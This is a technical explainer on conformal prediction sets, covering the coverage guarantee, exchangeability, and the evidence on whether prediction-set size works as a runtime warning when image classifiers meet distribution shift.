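# Conformal prediction sets as runtime uncertainty signals

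## How a prediction set is built and what its guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of any trained model into a set of possible answers, called a prediction set. For a photograph, the set might contain the labels "fox" and "dog"; for tomorrow's temperature, it might be the interval from 11 to 17 degrees. The user picks an error rate in advance, say 10%, and the sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, as long as new cases resemble the labelled cases the user set aside for calibration.

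Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders described another in 1999 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which is impractical for a large neural network. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and co-authors introduced split conformal prediction, which fits the model once. It is now by far the most common version, and "conformal prediction" refers to it from here on unless the text says otherwise.

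A deployed model answers every input, familiar or not. A classifier trained to name five kinds of road object outputs five probabilities that add up to one, whether the input is a clear photograph of a cyclist, the same scene in fog, or a fallen tree that belongs to none of the five kinds. These probabilities are unreliable as a warning. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an obstacle detector that reports 60% confidence where an obstacle turns up 99% of the time, or 99% confidence where the true figure is 60%, and calls such mismatches very common. An engineer wants a signal to stop, slow down or ask a person that is available before anyone knows the right answer. Set size looks like a good candidate because the set tends to grow when the model spreads its probability over several answers, and the set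 comes with a theoretical guarantee. Whether that guarantee also covers using set size as a warning depends on exactly what the theorem states.

### From a model to a set

Split conformal prediction takes five steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the data, then leave it alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the candidate answer y fits the model's output for the input x. Higher is worse. For a classifier, a simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the label y.
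3. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training (the calibration set) and compute the score of the true answer in each.
4. Sort these n scores and read off the threshold q, which is the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the target error rate, 1−α is the target coverage, and the brackets mean "round up".
5. For a new input x, compute the score of every candidate answer, and put into the prediction set each y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

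With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. With 1,000 cases it is the 901st. If the calibration set is too small, k exceeds the number of cases and no such score exists. In that case, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, so every prediction set contains every candidate answer. At α = 0.1 this happens with 8 cases or fewer, and at α = 0.01 with 98 or fewer.

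Suppose the road classifier has 99 calibration photographs, α = 0.1, and the 90th smallest score is 0.85. A label enters the set when 1 minus its probability is at most 0.85, which means its probability is at least 0.15. Three new photographs might then give the following results (the numbers are invented).

| Label | Clear day | Dusk | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cyclist | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
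| Car | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Lorry | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Traffic cone | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Labels in the prediction set | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The clear photograph gives a singleton, a set with exactly one label. If the object at dusk is really a traffic cone, the model's best guess is wrong but the set still contains the correct label. In fog the set contains every label, so it rules nothing out.

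Set size does not always grow with the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model had done better on the calibration photographs, so that the 90th smallest score was 0.4. A label then needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set. The clear photograph still yields a set with one label, but the other two yield empty sets because no label reaches 0.6. An empty set never contains the correct label, and here it appears on exactly the inputs where the model was least sure. A rule that raises a flag only when the set holds more than one label would not flag either of those two photographs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a small change to the rule that avoids empty sets, but for a different classification score. Any monitor that uses the simple score needs either a similar change or an explicit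 instruction to treat an empty set as a warning.

For numerical answers, the width of the prediction set signals uncertainty only if the score lets it vary between inputs. The most common score is the residual, the distance between the true value and the model's prediction. If the 90th smallest residual in a temperature forecast is 3 degrees, the prediction set is the forecast plus or minus 3 degrees, in calm weather and in storms alike. This keeps the coverage guarantee, but the width is constant. An engineer can make the width vary by estimating how noisy each input is and dividing the residual by that estimate. If the estimate is 1 degree on a calm day and 4 degrees on a stormy one, and the 90th smallest scaled residual is 1.8, the intervals are plus or minus 1.8 degrees and plus or minus 7.2 degrees. Another variant starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper quantile of the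 answer, and moves both ends outward or inward by the same constant.

In each of these methods, the conformal step contributes one number, q, which is the same for all inputs. Differences in set size therefore come from the model or the noise estimate, and a runtime monitor that uses set size is using the model's own uncertainty, rescaled.

### Why the answer is in the set

The proof is short and shows what the guarantee needs. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the true answer to the new input. Sₙ₊₁ is unknown at prediction time. By the fifth step, the true answer is in the prediction set exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

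We assume for now that no two of the n+1 scores are equal. The true answer is then in the set exactly when the new score has rank k or lower, counting from the smallest. If it does, at most k−1 calibration scores are smaller than it, so q, the k-th smallest calibration score, must be larger, and the answer is in the set. If the new score has rank k+1 or higher, at least k calibration scores are smaller, including q, so the answer is outside the set.

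If the new case resembles the calibration cases in the sense that any ordering of the n+1 cases is as likely as any other, the new score is equally likely to stand at each of the n+1 places. The probability of rank k or lower is then k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this fraction is at least 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1):

1−α ≤ P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

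With 99 calibration cases at α = 0.1, the probability is exactly 90%. With 20 cases it is 19/21, or 90.5%. The "n+1" in the formula for k matters in small samples. Using the plain 90% point of 20 scores would mean picking the 18th smallest, which lowers the probability to 18/21, about 86%. Gibbs and Candès (2021) use the plain version for simplicity in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, and the difference is tiny with the large calibration sets they have in mind.

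The lower bound still holds when scores tie, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the upper bound gains an extra term, the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. This term can matter for a classifier that rounds its probabilities, or gives a probability of almost 1 to a large share of inputs, because many scores are then equal.

The proof makes no assumption about the model's quality. It uses only the ranks of the scores, and any score can be ranked, so the theorem holds even for a neural network that nobody can analyse. It does require that the calibration scores and the new score are produced in the same way. Scores on the training data don't meet this requirement. A model usually fits cases it has seen better than new ones, so its training scores are too low, and so is a threshold computed from them. The requirement also fails if a developer chooses whichever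 of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration set and then sets the threshold on that same set. Coverage is then no longer certain to reach 1−α, because the calibration cases influenced the choice of model and the new case did not. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask the reader to explain this in an exercise.

### Exchangeability, and three ways to lose it

This equal footing is called exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and new cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck without replacement are also exchangeable, though they are not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. Daily temperatures through a spring are not exchangeable, because they tend to rise over the season, which makes some orders more likely than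 others.

When a team collects 10,000 labelled photographs, picks 1,000 at random for calibration and tests on the rest, the random selection makes the data exchangeable. Coverage on the test photographs will then be close to the target almost regardless of what the model does. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating this check over many random splits to find mistakes in the code. It doesn't show how the system will perform in deployment, where the team no longer randomizes the data.

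In use, exchangeability fails in three main ways, and set size responds differently to each.

Coverage can fall when the mix of inputs changes, even if the relation between input and answer stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Suppose that 80% of the calibration photographs show daylight scenes, where the sets contain the correct answer 95% of the time, and 20% show dusk, where they contain it 70% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which is on target. If 60% of the photographs show dusk in winter, coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, although the model and threshold are unchanged. If the sets are larger at dusk, the average set size also rises, and an engineer who plots it has a fair chance of noticing. Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors showed that one can correct for the shift by reweighting the calibration cases to match the new mix.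 As Gibbs and Candès point out, this requires that the input–answer relation stay constant and that the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each input be known or very accurately estimated.

**The relation between input and answer changes.** Gibbs and Candès give the example of financial markets, which can shift abruptly after new legislation or a major world event. Or suppose a bank's model predicts from income and debts whether a borrower will repay, and interest rates rise, so that borrowers with the same incomes and debts default more often. The distribution of inputs hasn't changed, so neither has the distribution of the model's outputs. With a fixed threshold, the prediction set depends only on the input, so set sizes also have the same distribution as at calibration, even though coverage has fallen. When only the relation between input and answer changes, a monitor that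 reads only set size can't detect it, whatever score is used. Detecting it requires the true answers.

The theory helps least when the system's own actions shape later data, because the calibration data were collected before the system acted on its sets. For example, a warehouse robot might calibrate its predictions of where people will walk on recordings made while a person steered it. Once the robot steers itself, it stops and swerves differently, and people walk differently around it. The system's actions can also determine which cases get labeled. If the robot asks for help whenever the set has more than one label, people supply the right answer only for those cases. A team that recalibrates on these answers will use only hard cases, get a threshold that is too high for ordinary ones, and see larger sets everywhere. Nobody checks the sets with a single label, so misses among them go unrecorded.

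Kasa and colleagues note that continually updating the model also amounts to a shift for conformal prediction, even when the data stream is perfectly stable, because the threshold was computed from the old model's scores.

If no event's probability in the field differs by more than d from its probability at calibration, coverage cannot fall by more than d. This bound is crude, and it is of little practical use because d is unknown without true answers from the field. Kasa and colleagues state that no method can guarantee coverage without some restriction on the shift. In their experiments on shifted images, standard conformal prediction consistently covered less often than its target. Online methods, which adjust the threshold after each observed hit or miss, make no assumption about the shift. However, they need the true answer after every prediction, and they control the share of hits over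 a long run, not the probability of a hit at each step.

### Three kinds of coverage

Even if exchangeability holds, the statement "the set contains the right answer 90% of the time" can be read in several ways, and the theorem supports only the weakest.

The theorem guarantees **marginal coverage**, meaning the 90% is an average over all inputs and all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. If many teams each collected their own calibration set and made one prediction, about nine in ten of the prediction sets would contain the correct answer.

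In practice, a team makes thousands of predictions with one calibration set. The **coverage given the calibration set** is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%, depending on which examples happened to be drawn. The team's threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores. For independent draws from one source, the exact distribution of the coverage is Beta with parameters k and n+1−k. This is because each score can be replaced by the fraction of the population that has a lower score. These fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold's coverage equals its own fraction, so the team's coverage is distributed like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vovk.

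When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, coverage across calibration sets has mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). At α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for n = 99 and about 1 point for n = 1,000. A team with 99 calibration cases has roughly a 6% chance of deploying a threshold that covers less than 85% of cases. With 1,000 cases, a bound in the textbook puts that chance below 0.7%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 cases are sufficient for most purposes. A team that cannot accept the risk of an unlucky calibration set can target slightly higher coverage than it needs. To be 90% sure that coverage is at least 90%, it would use 1,000 cases and an α of roughly 0.088.

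This calculation requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. If a coin toss decided which of two sites supplied both the calibration set and all later cases, the cases would be exchangeable as long as nothing else set them apart. They would not be independent, because they would all share that site's peculiarities.

A user cares about **coverage given the input**, the probability that the set contains the truth for this particular photograph or patient. Marginal coverage can be 90% even when coverage for some inputs is far lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example where marginal coverage is exactly 90% because the sets always contain the truth for one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and never for the other 10%.

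When inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues present the argument for this.

Suppose a method covers the true answer with probability at least 90% at every input, whatever the source of the data. Let x be any input and y any answer, however absurd. A slightly altered source could return the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise behave like the original. When inputs vary continuously, the original source practically never produces exactly x, so under the altered source the answer at x is y, and the method must include y there at least 90% of the time. But the alteration affects a sample of n cases with probability at most nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the method must also include y at x at least 90% of the time under the original source. This holds for any y, so the method includes each possible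 answer at x with probability at least 90%. If the answer is a number, the prediction interval is therefore infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

A trivial rule that ignores the data does just as well. It outputs all answers with probability 90% and none otherwise. The result goes back to a 2012 paper by Vovk and is the subject of *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Rina Foygel Barber and others. The argument applies to every continuous data source, so a method cannot be narrow for well-behaved data and wide only for strange data.

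Coverage can be guaranteed within groups if the groups are few and the team fixes them in advance. The team computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases, and the rank argument then applies within each group. Each threshold therefore rests on fewer cases. If a thousand cases split evenly over ten groups, each group has 100, and its coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 for a single threshold set on all thousand. Each case's group must also be known at the time of prediction. This is possible for photographs taken at dusk but not for photographs on which the model is wrong, which are the ones a runtime monitor needs to detect.

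### A bound on misses is not a bound on missed alarms

Most users would first write a rule that acts on the label when the set is a singleton and asks a person when the set has more than one label. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.1 and exactly 90% coverage, 100 sets miss the right answer. If 800 of the sets are singletons and all 100 misses fall among them, the system is wrong on 100 of the 800 cases where it acts, an error rate of 12.5%. It asks for help on the other 200 cases, where every set contains the right answer.

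Misses can be concentrated among the singletons without violating the theorem, which bounds only the overall miss rate. If a share r of all sets are singletons, the error rate among them can be as high as α/r. With α = 0.1, that is 12.5% at r = 0.8, 50% at r = 0.2, and 100% at r = 0.1. The guarantee therefore limits singleton errors least when a model rarely produces singletons, which is also when a singleton seems most reassuring.

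The misses could equally well fall elsewhere. The table compares the case just described with a second model that has the same accuracy, coverage and number of singletons. Both sets of figures are invented and consistent with the theorem.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sets that contain the right answer | 900 | 900 |
| Singletons | 800 | 800 |
| Singletons that are wrong | 100 | 0 |
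| Larger sets that miss the right answer | 0 | 100 |
| Cases where the model's top label is wrong | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong top labels that set size flags | 50 | 150 |
| Right top labels that set size flags | 150 | 50 |

Set size, used as an alarm, catches a third of model A's errors and all of model B's. An engineer who looks only at overall coverage and a histogram of set sizes cannot tell the two models apart. An alarm's usefulness depends on the share of errors it catches and the share of correct answers it interrupts, and the coverage theorem limits neither.

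The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed its target, but it doesn't limit the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a poor model still needs wide sets, and that no bound on size follows without assumptions about the model. Kasa and colleagues observe that a method that outputs every possible label for every input trivially satisfies the minimum coverage requirement.

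Set size can also vary for reasons unrelated to the input. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the coverage guarantee holds even if the score is a random number unrelated to the photograph, in which case the sets are random samples of the labels. In the five-label case, each label then passes the threshold with a probability of about 90%, independently of the others, so about 59% of the sets hold all five labels, 33% hold four, and 8% hold three or fewer. Coverage is on target, but a monitor that treated the small sets as the safe ones would be responding to random variation. Set size is informative when the score ranks hard inputs above easy ones, which is an empirical property of the model and the data. Angelopoulos and Bates call this property adaptivity. They say that the coverage guarantee does not imply it, but they consider it non-negotiable in deployment.

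Size-stratified coverage tests whether prediction sets cover equally well at every input. It groups labelled cases by the size of their prediction set, computes coverage within each group, and reports the lowest figure. If coverage were equal at every input, each group would show about 90%. Model A's coverage is 87.5% for singletons and 100% for larger sets, while model B's is 100% and 50%, so their scores are 87.5% and 50%. Model A does much better on this test, although set size is a perfect alarm for model B and a poor one for model A. The test measures how evenly the misses are spread, which is the right thing to measure if people will rely on the contents of every set. Someone who will act on singletons and hand over the rest wants as many of the misses as possible to fall in the larger sets, which a person will look at anyway.

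When a singleton set is used as a signal of confidence, the number to measure is the error rate among singletons. Measuring it requires only labelled cases that were not used to set the threshold. If 800 of those cases produce singletons and 100 of the singletons are wrong, the estimated error rate is 12.5%, with a standard error of a little over 1 percentage point. Angelopoulos and Bates give a separate worked example for the related problem of a classifier that abstains when it is unsure. Like the theorem, the estimate relies on exchangeability, so it applies to data like the labelled cases and can be wrong if the inputs or the answers change.

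## An image classifier tested on altered photographs

If the inputs change after calibration, the engineer usually has no fresh labels to measure the error rate with, and can only hope that the prediction sets will grow. Image classification is a good way to test whether they do. Researchers have built several altered versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and every altered photograph still has a known label. One can therefore set the threshold on ordinary photographs, keep it fixed, and compare coverage and set size between the ordinary and altered photographs.

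The outcome depends heavily on the nonconformity score.

### Three scores, and how each lets set size vary

The simple score from the road example, 1 minus the label's probability, is usually called the threshold score, or THR. (Some papers call it LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier".) A label enters the prediction set only if its probability is at least some threshold t. The probabilities add up to one, so a set can hold at most 1/t labels, or ten if t is 0.1. As a network spreads its probability over more labels, the THR set therefore grows at first and then becomes empty.

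Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Emmanuel Candès designed adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020 to make coverage more even between easy and hard inputs. APS ranks the labels from most to least probable and scores each one by adding its probability to those of the labels above it. The set contains the labels whose scores do not exceed the threshold. It is therefore empty when the top label's probability alone exceeds the threshold, which happens when the network is most confident. The small change that Angelopoulos and Bates describe for this score prevents empty sets by also including the label at which the total crosses the threshold.

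Regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty λ to a label's APS score for every place it ranks below a chosen rank k. A label at rank r then scores at least λ(r − k), whatever the probabilities, so RAPS also caps the size of the set.

This example applies the three scores to three invented images. The THR floor is 0.1, the APS and RAPS thresholds are both 0.95, and the RAPS penalty is 0.1 per place below rank 2. APS and RAPS both include the label at which the running total crosses the threshold.

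| Probabilities from the network | THR set size | APS set size | RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 on each of 5 labels | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.02 on each of 50 labels | 0 | 48 | 10 |

If the single label in the top row is wrong, all three scores produce a wrong singleton. The scores use only the probabilities, so switching between them can't help with that image.

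Real networks tend to assign tiny probabilities to hundreds of labels, so the running total in APS rises slowly and its sets include many irrelevant labels. Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, report an average of 20.95 labels per APS set on ordinary ImageNet photographs at a 90% target, against 3.29 for RAPS. They also tried replacing every probability with a constant, so that only the ranking of the labels counted. For one network (Inception), this reduced the average set from 88.18 labels to 6.33 at the same coverage.

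That second change, however, is useless for a runtime monitor. Huang and colleagues prove that with ranks alone every set holds either k or k − 1 labels, chosen at random, where k is now the smallest number of top guesses that contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. Set size therefore carries no information about the image, even though the sets are small and coverage is on target. Their proposal restores some of that information by keeping the top probability. A low average set size, which most of this literature treats as the goal, is thus poor evidence that size works as a warning.

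### Coverage and set size under a fixed threshold

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, ran what they describe as the first evaluation of these methods under shift with large datasets and networks. The networks are old by now, but the design is clean. They took six: two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and four vision transformers (a small and a larger version each of two families, DeiT and ViT). They set each threshold on half of ImageNet's validation photographs at 90% target coverage, averaged over ten random splits, and then used the same threshold on four altered collections:

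- ImageNet-V2, 10,000 new photographs that its makers collected to match the original as closely as they could
- ImageNet-C, the validation photographs with artificial damage at five levels of severity, of which Kasa and Taylor used Gaussian noise, motion blur, brightness and contrast
- ImageNet-R, 30,000 drawings, cartoons and other renderings
- ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs that people can classify and a ResNet-50 gets wrong

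The results below are for ViT-B, the most accurate of the six on ordinary photographs. Each cell gives coverage, then the mean number of labels per set. The figures for artificial damage are averages over the five levels.

| Test photographs | THR | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0%, 1.19 | 90.0%, 4.64 | 89.9%, 1.54 |
| Brightness | 85.6%, 1.22 | 89.9%, 8.26 | 87.8%, 1.78 |
| Gaussian noise | 72.8%, 1.16 | 91.2%, 34.06 | 81.7%, 2.65 |
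| Motion blur | 71.8%, 1.16 | 89.4%, 27.10 | 80.1%, 2.56 |
| Contrast | 68.2%, 1.04 | 91.3%, 82.53 | 79.4%, 3.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 58.1%, 0.95 | 83.6%, 27.47 | 67.9%, 3.20 |
| ImageNet-A | 48.6%, 1.20 | 80.3%, 16.39 | 63.6%, 3.13 |

Kasa and Taylor report that coverage falls and average set size rises under shift, and they treat the rise as a sign of the network's greater uncertainty. Coverage does fall almost everywhere, but the claim about set size is only partly right for THR. Counting the four kinds of damage separately, six networks tested on seven altered collections give 42 comparisons. Mean THR set size rose in 33 of them and fell in nine. All nine falls were in transformers, four of them in ViT-B. ViT-B's mean set size never rose by more than 0.03 labels. On ImageNet-A, its coverage dropped from 90% to 49% while its mean set size went from 1.19 labels to 1.20.

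A plot of mean THR set size for this network would not have alerted an engineer to a problem. The contrast figures pool the severity levels, which hides how far coverage fell at the highest ones. Coverage for ViT-B was 85% at the mildest level, 64% at the fourth and 28% at the fifth.

The two ResNets' THR sets grew on all seven collections, but this signal was weak relative to the loss of coverage. ResNet-50's sets contained the correct label for 90% of ordinary photographs, with 2.05 labels on average, and for 3% of ImageNet-A, with 3.08. The makers of ImageNet-A chose photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the 3% is poor evidence of how such a network behaves under everyday shifts. The other collections have no such selection. A translucent watermark on the validation photographs reduced ResNet-50's THR coverage to 66%, with 3.07 labels per set. Even on ImageNet-V2, the closest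 imitation of the original data, coverage with THR and RAPS was between 77% and 84% for all six networks.

Among the six networks, THR set size fell more often for the more accurate ones. A plausible reason is that an accurate network usually gives the true label a high probability on the calibration photographs. This raises the minimum probability a label needs to enter the set, and few labels can reach it on a strange image. But six networks are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from that of network design.

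APS sets, by contrast, grew in 40 of the 42 comparisons, often by a factor of five or more, and for ViT-B they grew enough to hold coverage near 90% on all four kinds of damage. Anyone monitoring mean APS set size would notice the change but could not tell from it how bad the change is. The contrast-damaged photographs have the largest sets and full coverage, while ImageNet-A has sets a fifth as large and coverage of 80%. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A include only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which may affect their set sizes, so the artificially damaged photographs are the better comparison. Set sizes on ordinary photographs also vary a great deal between models. DeiT-S, one of the transformers, had APS sets of 90.53 labels on ordinary photographs, and its sets shrank on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the two exceptions among the 42 comparisons.

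RAPS falls in between. For ViT-B, its sets roughly doubled in size under heavy damage, but the penalty kept them from growing enough to reach the required coverage.

### Small wrong sets and empty sets

The average can fall for two reasons. The network may put nearly all its probability on a wrong label, in which case every score gives a set containing only that label. Or it may spread its probability thinly, in which case APS produces a large set, while THR produces a small or empty one because few or no labels reach its probability floor. The difference between the THR and APS columns suggests that the second kind of failure is common on damaged photographs. The misses that remain under APS must come largely from images where the network ranks the true label low and concentrates its probability on other labels.

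The THR sets for ViT-B on ImageNet-R have an average size of 0.95, so some must be empty. The averages give a rough bound on how much this matters for an alarm that fires when a set holds more than one label. For 100 such images, the sets hold about 95 labels in total. Each empty set pulls the total one below 100, and each multi-label set pushes it up by at least one, so empty sets outnumber multi-label sets by at least five. About 42 of the 100 sets miss the true label. The alarm catches the most misses if no singletons are wrong, and even then at least 23 of the 42 misses are empty sets, which do not trigger it. With fewer empty sets, there would also be fewer multi-label sets, so more misses would have to be singletons.

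How much an alarm gains by firing on empty sets too depends on the number of wrong singletons, which nobody can recover from averages.

Coverage can be low for rare classes even without a shift between calibration and test data. Kasa and Taylor also tested PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for 11% of the images. Calibration and test data had the same imbalance, and overall coverage was close to the 90% target, at 89.9% for ViT-B with THR. But coverage averaged over species was only 46%, and 74% of species fell below the target. The sets were larger for rare species, but not nearly large enough (they held 2.42 labels when averaged over species and 1.56 when averaged over images). Separate thresholds for each species raised the species average to 66%, but the sets then averaged 10.6 labels per image. Many species have too few photographs for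 a reliable threshold, or for a reliable estimate of coverage.

### Newer networks and a correction from the raw outputs

Better networks have not removed the problem. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) studied 17 foundation models, large networks pre-trained on very broad data and then adapted to a task. They calibrated on ImageNet and tested on shifted versions of it. APS met or nearly met its coverage target on every version, but with much larger sets, while RAPS and THR fell short. Transformer models held up better than convolutional ones.

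They also found that APS set size can change even when the images stay the same. Temperature scaling is a standard adjustment that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant so that its probabilities match its accuracy more closely. For one model, DINOv2-B, a constant of 1.1 raised the average APS set on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 7.50 labels to 10.46, while the average THR set stayed at 1.36. An engineer whose alarm triggers when an APS set exceeds a fixed size would have to choose that size again after every such adjustment.

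A deeper problem is that the probabilities may already have lost the information a monitor needs. A network computes a raw output for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this step removes any information about the image contained in the overall level of the logits. Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, give an example using two images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 on the first image and 0.998 on the second, but it was right only on the first, and the true label for the second ranked 27th.

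They recover the lost level with a quantity called free energy, F(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x)), where f_k(x) is the logit for label k (leaving out a temperature constant). Its negative, −F(x), was 32.49 for the easy image and 14.08 for the hard one. They multiply the nonconformity score by a weight G(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(−βF(x))), which is close to −F(x) when −F(x) is large and β is, say, 1. Multiplying an image's scores by G(x) is the same as dividing its threshold by G(x), so the hard image gets a threshold about 2.3 times as high as the easy one's and, usually, a larger set. The coverage guarantee still holds because the same fixed formula weights both calibration and new cases. Kasa and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, for a similar purpose.

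Attar and colleagues tested this on unfamiliar images by calibrating a network on CIFAR-100 at a 90% coverage target, then giving it photographs of places from another dataset, Places365. Coverage is meaningless here, so only set size matters.

| Score | CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of places |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 | 6.18 |
| APS with energy weight | 3.16 | 86.76 |
| RAPS | 3.13 | 3.70 |
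| RAPS with energy weight | 3.13 | 5.53 |

APS sets jump in size because an APS score never exceeds 1, so once the weight pushes an image's threshold above 1, all 100 labels enter the set. The RAPS penalty raises the scores of low-ranked labels above 1, so the correction mostly preserves the cap on set size. At a 95% target, the energy weight barely changed the size of RAPS sets on the photographs of places (9.05 labels against 8.95), but it shrank the sets on familiar photographs.

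An image that belongs to none of the classes should get a set of nearly all the labels. The test is less informative about damaged photographs of familiar things, which have a correct label but for which the network may produce normal-looking logits for a wrong one. Attar and colleagues also count an empty set as a proper warning, and say a small non-empty set is the output to avoid. Average set size measures the occurrence of such sets only indirectly.

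Their figures also show that an absolute set size means little on its own. On ordinary ImageNet photographs at a 90% target, their APS sets for a ResNet-50 averaged 1.60 labels, while Kasa and Taylor's averaged 9.06 for the same network design. Different trained weights or different versions of APS could explain the difference.

### Set size as a coarse summary

Some of the information that set size leaves out is available without a new score. Split conformal prediction implicitly computes a conformal p-value for each label, which is the rank of the label's score among the calibration scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low p-value means the label fits badly. The prediction set contains the labels whose p-value exceeds α. At α = 0.05, two images can have sets of the same size even though every excluded label has a p-value of 0.04 on one image and 0.001 on the other.

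Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, build their alternatives to set size on credal sets, which are families of probability distributions compatible with given bounds (here, the p-values). One of the resulting measures is the logarithm of the set size, averaged over all error levels between 0 and 1 instead of taken at a single level.

The experiment tested how well these uncertainty measures separate clean from shifted images, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and THR scores. Each figure is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would give a figure of 50.

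| Measure of uncertainty | CIFAR-100 photographs | Damaged CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Set size at α = 0.01 | 82.8 | 65.3 |
| Set size at α = 0.05 | 53.9 | 51.6 |
| Set size at α = 0.10 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Log set size averaged over all error levels | 86.2 | 68.9 |
| 1 minus the top probability | 85.5 | 68.6 |

At α = 0.10, every set had the same size, so set size was exactly as good a signal as a coin toss. This is partly because Chau and colleagues put the top label into any set that would otherwise be empty, which they acknowledge removes the warning an empty set gives. The result still matters for choosing α, because a network that is right more than 90% of the time rarely needs a second label to reach a 90% target. That leaves a size alarm with almost nothing to react to except empty sets.

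The results in the last two rows are weaker. The best conformal measure beats the top probability by less than a percentage point, and with APS, RAPS and one related score, the top probability identified the network's errors better than all of the paper's new measures. That fits the earlier point that the conformal step only rescales the network's own uncertainty. On damaged photographs, no measure scores above 69.

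In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) sorted radio galaxies into three classes, so set size was a coarse measure with only three possible values for non-empty sets. They found a weak correlation between set size and the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many possible settings of its weights. They conclude that the two measures capture different things, but a weak correlation does not show which is the better guide to errors.

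### Auditing the classifier with a few new labels

If the classifier's probabilities are the weak point, a small number of labelled examples from the new conditions may help more than a more sophisticated conformal score. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) leave the old classifier unchanged and split the new labelled examples into two parts. They use one part to train a second, simpler model, the audit model, to predict whether the old classifier's top label is right, and the other to set the conformal threshold.

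Suppose the old classifier has two classes and gives "tumour" a probability of 0.99, while the audit model estimates a 0.6 chance that this label is right. The method replaces the classifier's probabilities with 0.6 for "tumour" and 0.4 for "no tumour", then continues as in ordinary split conformal prediction. When the classifier is confidently wrong, the prediction set can now include both labels, which would be unlikely with a score based only on the 0.99. Marginal coverage holds under the new conditions even if the audit model is poor, because the threshold is computed from data collected under those conditions.

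Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images from two hospitals. The old classifier had trained on images from one, and 10% of the new images came from the other. With 200 to 2,000 labelled examples, every method they compared reached 90% coverage overall, including standard conformal prediction with a new threshold. But the standard method fell well short of 90% on images where the old classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered more of those images with a similar average set size. Retraining the classifier on the same few examples gave needlessly large sets that hardly differed between images where the old classifier was reliable and those where it wasn't.

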